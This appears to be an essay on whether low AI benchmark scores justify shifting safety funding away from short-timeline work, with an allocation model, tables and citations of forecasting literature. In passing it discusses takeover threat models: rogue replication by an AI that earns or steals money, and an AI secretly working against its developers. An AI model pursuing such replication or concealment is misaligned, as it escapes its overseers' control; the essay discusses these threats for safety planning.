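FrontierCode 2.0 is the benchmark most closely tied to a grave danger, because AI could hardly take over AI research without writing code that other engineers can rely on. Its demanding standards also matter, because code can pass automatic tests and still not be good enough. When METR tried an agent on a few real software tasks in 2025, the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. If the best models scored 5% on FrontierCode 2.0 after a serious effort to raise the score, that would be useful evidence that they couldn't do most of an AI company's engineering. They score 49%, which is too high to provide similar evidence.

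DAYJOB: Tax has by far the lowest score of the five. Its 50 assignments come with 1,789 files, and agents must search clients' records for problems the clients may have missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. An attempt must meet 95% of the marking criteria to pass, so many of the failures could be nearly complete. The result is good evidence that AI can't yet replace tax advisers without supervision, though some advisers could still lose their jobs if AI does the easier parts.

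A low score on the tax assignments is no evidence that a model can't hack. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% of its attempts at them, yet it scored 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench, and OpenAI judged that it had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. This suggests checking any reassuring low score against models already known to be dangerous. If one of them also fails the test, failing it can't rule out that danger.

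CoreCraft, a simulated start-up, is relevant to rogue replication because an AI system without human support might have to earn money. In late 2025, METR could cite agents' mistakes with a vending machine as a reason to doubt that rogue replication was feasible. Claude Fable 5.1 now scores 77.4% on CoreCraft, which weakens that reason, although the simulation is much more forgiving than the real world, where there are fraud investigators. A low score wouldn't have ruled out rogue replication, because a rogue system could steal money instead of earning it.

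A more relevant low score is the models' failure to design AI evaluations that METR's staff found useful. A system that can't do this would have trouble replacing researchers, and progress may be slower here than in coding. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. But METR already rates the newer models as borderline at this task, and AI could speed up research considerably even if people still designed the evaluations.

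### Would a long stall on ARC-AGI be informative?

The ARC Prize Foundation offers another reason to take low scores seriously, based on the history of its tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models grew larger and improved at many things between 2019 and 2024 but still could not solve ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. The Foundation says ARC-AGI-1 was then the only benchmark that precisely identified this change, and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 tracked the improvement in reasoning that made AI coding tools so useful.

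If scores on the ARC-AGI series rise mainly when models gain new kinds of ability, a test in the series that stays unsolved for years would suggest that no such ability has arrived. The best support for that premise is that ARC-AGI-1 stayed unsolved as models grew larger and mastered many other tests. The Foundation adds that even early 2026 models did poorly on it when they had to answer without reasoning first.

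But the claim rests on one major change, which the Foundation identified afterwards in tests it had designed. Other measures rose too, and Bengio and colleagues report especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models reason for longer. The Foundation also believes that training on huge numbers of similar puzzles raised scores on both of its earlier tests, so part of the rise may have had little to do with general reasoning. And in July 2026, ARC-AGI-3 missed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability.

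The larger problem is that ARC-AGI-1 detected reasoning models only when they arrived, so it gave no advance warning. In the summer of 2024, someone could have correctly concluded from its best score that AI still lacked this kind of reasoning. But they could not have predicted from five years of slow progress that o3 would change that within months.

If many well-funded teams tried to solve ARC-AGI-4 with good harnesses and progress still stalled for a long time, that would be moderate evidence that AI had not yet acquired whatever new ability the test requires. It would not be evidence that any particular catastrophe requires the same ability.

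## How far should a low score shift safety priorities?

Even a correct forecast that dangerous AI is probably far off isn't enough to justify the last step of the argument, which is to relax urgent safety work. That decision also depends on how much good each kind of work would do if danger were near and if it weren't, and how much harm would come from guessing wrong in either direction.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also find it credible that nothing will happen, but the mayor would be irresponsible to plan on that. If a new reading lowered the chance to 17%, the evacuation plan should stay much as it was. If it lowered the chance to 2%, the town could reasonably spend some of the evacuation money on something else. An unsolved benchmark could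 resemble either reading, depending on how closely the test is tied to the danger.

### A model for splitting the effort

Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget for AI safety. It spends a share s on work that helps only if dangerous AI arrives within about three years, such as monitoring AI agents, and the rest on work that helps only if there is more time, such as doctoral fellowships. The probability that dangerous AI arrives within about three years is p.

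Returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, so early grants in a neglected area are worth much more than later ones. Short-timeline work also counts double, on the assumption that few other people will have time to do it. The expected value of a split is then

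V = 2p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s).

The best split is the one where an extra dollar would do equal good on either side, so that 2p/s equals (1 − p)/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = 2p ÷ (2p + 1 − p).

The table applies this formula to the earlier probabilities for different kinds of test, all starting from 30%. Of the last two columns, one drops the double weight and the other gives it to long-timeline work.

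| Evidence | Chance that danger is near | Best short-timeline share, short work counts double | Both count equally | Long work counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 46% | 30% | 18% |
| Unrelated test, unsolved | 26% | 42% | 26% | 15% |
| Necessary-condition test with a possibly faulty harness, unsolved | 18% | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| Necessary-condition test, unsolved | 4% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
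| Unrelated test, solved | 35% | 52% | 35% | 21% |
| Necessary-condition test, solved | 34% | 51% | 34% | 21% |
| Smoking-gun test, solved | 81% | 90% | 81% | 68% |

An unsolved test that has almost nothing to do with danger lowers the short-timeline share from 46% to 42%. (The probability is 26.3% before rounding.) An unsolved test of a true necessary condition for danger lowers the share to 8%. Changing the weights matters more than the unrelated test, since someone who gives long-timeline work double weight should spend only 18% on short-timeline work before seeing any score. But under all three weightings, the unrelated test moves the share by less than five percentage points, and the necessary-condition test cuts it by more than four-fifths.

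The formula also gives the loss from each mistake. If the test is unrelated to danger and the foundation ignores it, keeping the share at 46% when 42% would be best, the loss is equivalent to wasting 0.4% of the budget. Reorganising the grants would probably cost more than that. If the foundation instead mistakes the unrelated test for a necessary condition and cuts the share to 8%, the loss is equivalent to wasting 35% of the budget. If the test really is a necessary condition and the foundation ignores it, the loss is equivalent to wasting 30%.

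The two large mistakes are about equally bad, so the best share depends heavily on how confident the foundation is that a dangerous system would have to pass the test. If it thinks the test is equally likely to be a necessary condition or unrelated, an unsolved result lowers the probability of near-term danger to 22% and the best share to 36%. Even if it is 90% confident that the test is a necessary condition, the best share is 20%, not 8%. Nobody has shown that ARC-AGI or Humanity's Last Exam warrants confidence close to 90%.

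The model always assigns some share to both kinds of work because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which is a result of the chosen function rather than evidence about AI safety. The model also assumes that no work is useful under both short and long timelines. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* expects short-timeline work to carry over fairly well if timelines turn out to be long, and long-timeline work to carry over less well if they turn out to be short. If a quarter of short-timeline work also counted as long-timeline work, the best share at 30% would be 62% instead of 46%. An unrelated unsolved test would then lower it to 56%, still well above the simpler model's initial 46%.

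### Should short-timeline work count double?

The double weight is a guess, but the reasoning behind it predates today's AI systems. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives early, while many others will have time to prepare for AI that arrives late. If returns diminish, extra work does more good on the problem that will receive less work in total.

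Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. His first model estimates the relative value of extra work on early AI by multiplying three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with later AI, how relevant today's work would be to each, and how much more work the later problem will eventually receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on early AI therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though they thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

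Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that extra work today attracts more people to the same problem later. With the same researchers' estimates, this model makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He designed the models to be wrong in opposite directions, and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early AI. Using the lowest estimate for every quantity in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and using the highest gives about 150.

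Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives some people a reason to drop the double weight. They considered both how much anyone could do to prevent an AI takeover and how good the future would be if people avoided one. They estimated that such a future would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035 than by the end of 2027, mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30 to 50% more in that case.

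MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. The estimates are rough, and MacAskill and Taylor say that repeating the exercise on a different day could easily have changed the ranking.

How far a low score should shift priorities depends partly on who is deciding. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, tentatively suggests that the AI safety field should plan around the date by which advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving. People at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on earlier dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

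### Why late starts are costly

Some safety work is hard to set up at short notice, even with funding. *We need unhobbled donors*, a forum post urging donors to give sooner, points out that organisations need years to build a track record and earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies. A foundation that closes a monitoring programme can later restore its budget in a day, but the staff may have other jobs by then. The post argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late.

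In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and that even people who doubted this should give it more than a 10% chance and want a plan for it. At a minimum, model weights would have to be secure by then, and the first AI to greatly speed up safety research must not be secretly working against its developers. Neither safeguard is much use if finished a year late. An unrelated unsolved test leaves the probability at 26%, far above Hobbhahn's 10%, so it gives no reason to stop preparing, whereas a true necessary-condition test would lower it below 10%.

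*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates what share of its capital a funder should spend each year to give AGI the best chance of going well. If making AGI safe is moderately difficult, the best rate for the 2020s is about 30% a year if AGI is expected around 2030, 12% if around 2040, and 10% if around 2050. If it is hard, the rates for the same dates are about 35%, 8% and 5%.

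Evidence that pushes the expected date of AGI back by a decade can therefore justify a much lower ideal spending rate. But Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, so even a funder who became convinced that AGI was 20 years further away would have had reason to spend more. The results depend on their guesses about things like how quickly returns diminish, and they acknowledge that the model handles other people's research poorly. The estimate of actual spending is also four years old.

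A funder might save money now and spend it when AI solves an important benchmark. Cook and Corlouer tested a similar idea by adding a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI in which the funder knows it is coming. A six-month alarm improved the funder's results by 36% on their measure of success, but it also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. One plausible reason is that emergency money does more good if trained teams already exist to receive it.

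Waiting has another drawback if many donors do it. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* describes a donor whose billion dollars would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, other donors' fortunes in AI companies will have grown just as much, and the donor's share of the total will be tiny. This assumes that a donor's influence is proportional to their share of the funding, which may not be true if better uses for the money appear later.

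### Why false alarms are costly

Too much urgent work can also damage credibility. In a Forethought essay, Ord predicts trouble when 2027 ends, because many news outlets treated *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, as a precise forecast. If the year passes without such an event, people may dismiss the wider concern along with the date. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt similarly worried that too much confident work on early AI would look silly and make people take later warnings less seriously.

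Katja Grace replies to this kind of worry in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a shepherd should accept up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf. So a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, provided the warning would save the flock. By that standard, neither a fall from 30% to 26% nor a fall to 4% is a reason to keep quiet. Grace wants people to score forecasters' predictions instead of shaming anyone whose warning doesn't come true.

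A commenter on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that the neighbours have less to lose than the person raising the alarm. If a wolf is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they should stop coming once the chance falls below 10%, and then nobody will answer the next alarm. AI safety researchers have the same difficulty with legislators, who have many other problems. If the chance is 4%, a researcher could be right to issue a warning that a legislator could be right to set aside for other work, but at 26% both should act.

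Rules written in a hurry can also be bad. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Ord gives the example of American restrictions on exporting advanced computer chips to China. They may slow China down for a few years, but if powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2035, they will have given Chinese companies a strong incentive and 13 years to build their own chip industry.

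However, asking for better evidence can be a delaying tactic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose that the first AI rules should help governments discover and study the risks. A duty to report serious incidents would be one such rule. It would be useful whether timelines are short or long, so a low benchmark score is little reason to drop it.

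The best argument for relaxing short-timeline priorities is that urgent work can take resources from slower work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered a case where the main risk seemed decades away and research on a specific danger could easily turn out to address the wrong problem. He thought that doing such research too early might have less than a tenth of the value of doing it later, while building up a field or choosing a better direction might be worth ten times as much if done early.

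By 2026 Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were certainly enough time. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that AI arrives first. He concludes that people in AI safety probably undervalue slow projects, although governments and the rest of society prepare too little for early AI.

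Ord's case for slow work rests on uncertainty about timelines, not on low benchmark scores, so it would apply just as well if AI had solved every test. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2026, Ord's median estimate for transformative AI was still 2038, but he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He recommends preparing for both.

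Moving money out of AI safety altogether also requires comparing AI risk with other risks. In the comments on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one person responded to the claim that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies present efforts. They said it depends on the chance in later decades, and on how likely and how damaging other catastrophes are. A low score on a coded-grid puzzle or an academic exam provides no evidence about the risk of a natural pandemic or a nuclear war, so it can supply only part of that comparison.

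### Which cuts can be reversed?

If new evidence could soon change the forecast, choices that are easy to undo are safer. The table shows four ways to relax short-timeline work.

| Change | How to reverse it | What is lost in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Move next year's monitoring grants to fellowships | Fund monitoring again the following year | A year of work, and perhaps some staff |
| Close a monitoring team | Recruit and train a new one | The old team's experience |
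| Stop campaigning for an incident-reporting bill | Wait for another chance to pass it | Reports of any incidents before then |
| Relax security around model weights | Tighten it again | Control of any copy stolen in between |

A small fall in the probability of near-term danger could justify postponing a new monitoring grant for a few months, but not leaving model weights poorly protected, because fixing the security after a theft would be useless. Intermediate choices are often available. A foundation can stop expanding a team without closing it, and a legislature can pass a rule that expires after three years unless renewed, which also reduces the risk of being stuck with a bad rule.

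Delaney argues that switching from short-timeline plans to long ones is generally easier than the reverse, because people who discover they have more time can use it to make a new plan. The exception is work whose stages must happen in sequence, such as building a movement or negotiating some international agreements. Nobody can postpone ten years of that work until 2030 and still finish by 2035. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to protect some slow projects as well as the urgent ones, and to avoid large, sudden shifts of resources between them.

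### What if AI solves the test?

People who resist large cuts to short-timeline work after a low score should be equally cautious about large increases after a high one. In the model with double weight, the best short-timeline share rises from 46% to 52% when an unrelated test is solved, and only to 51% when a necessary-condition test is solved. Cancelling doctoral fellowships because GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would be the same kind of mistake as cancelling monitoring because earlier models scored below 1%.

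A solved test deserves a larger response if few harmless systems could pass it, as with the smoking-gun test in the first table, or if solving it removes a specific reason for expecting delay. Hobbhahn once thought there was about a 30% chance that models' difficulty in using extra computing well while they answer would be a serious obstacle to short timelines. OpenAI's o1 and o3 convinced him that it probably wasn't. If such an obstacle would certainly have prevented near-term danger, ruling it out would raise a 30% estimate of that danger to 43%, and the best short-timeline share from 46% to 60%. That is a substantial change, but it rests on a claim about what was holding AI back, which other people can examine and dispute.

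Treating every hard benchmark as a necessary condition would produce much larger swings. A foundation that did so with ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025 would have cut its short-timeline share from 46% to 8%. When AI solved the test 16 months later, the foundation would have had to raise the share to 51% and rely on teams it had stopped funding.
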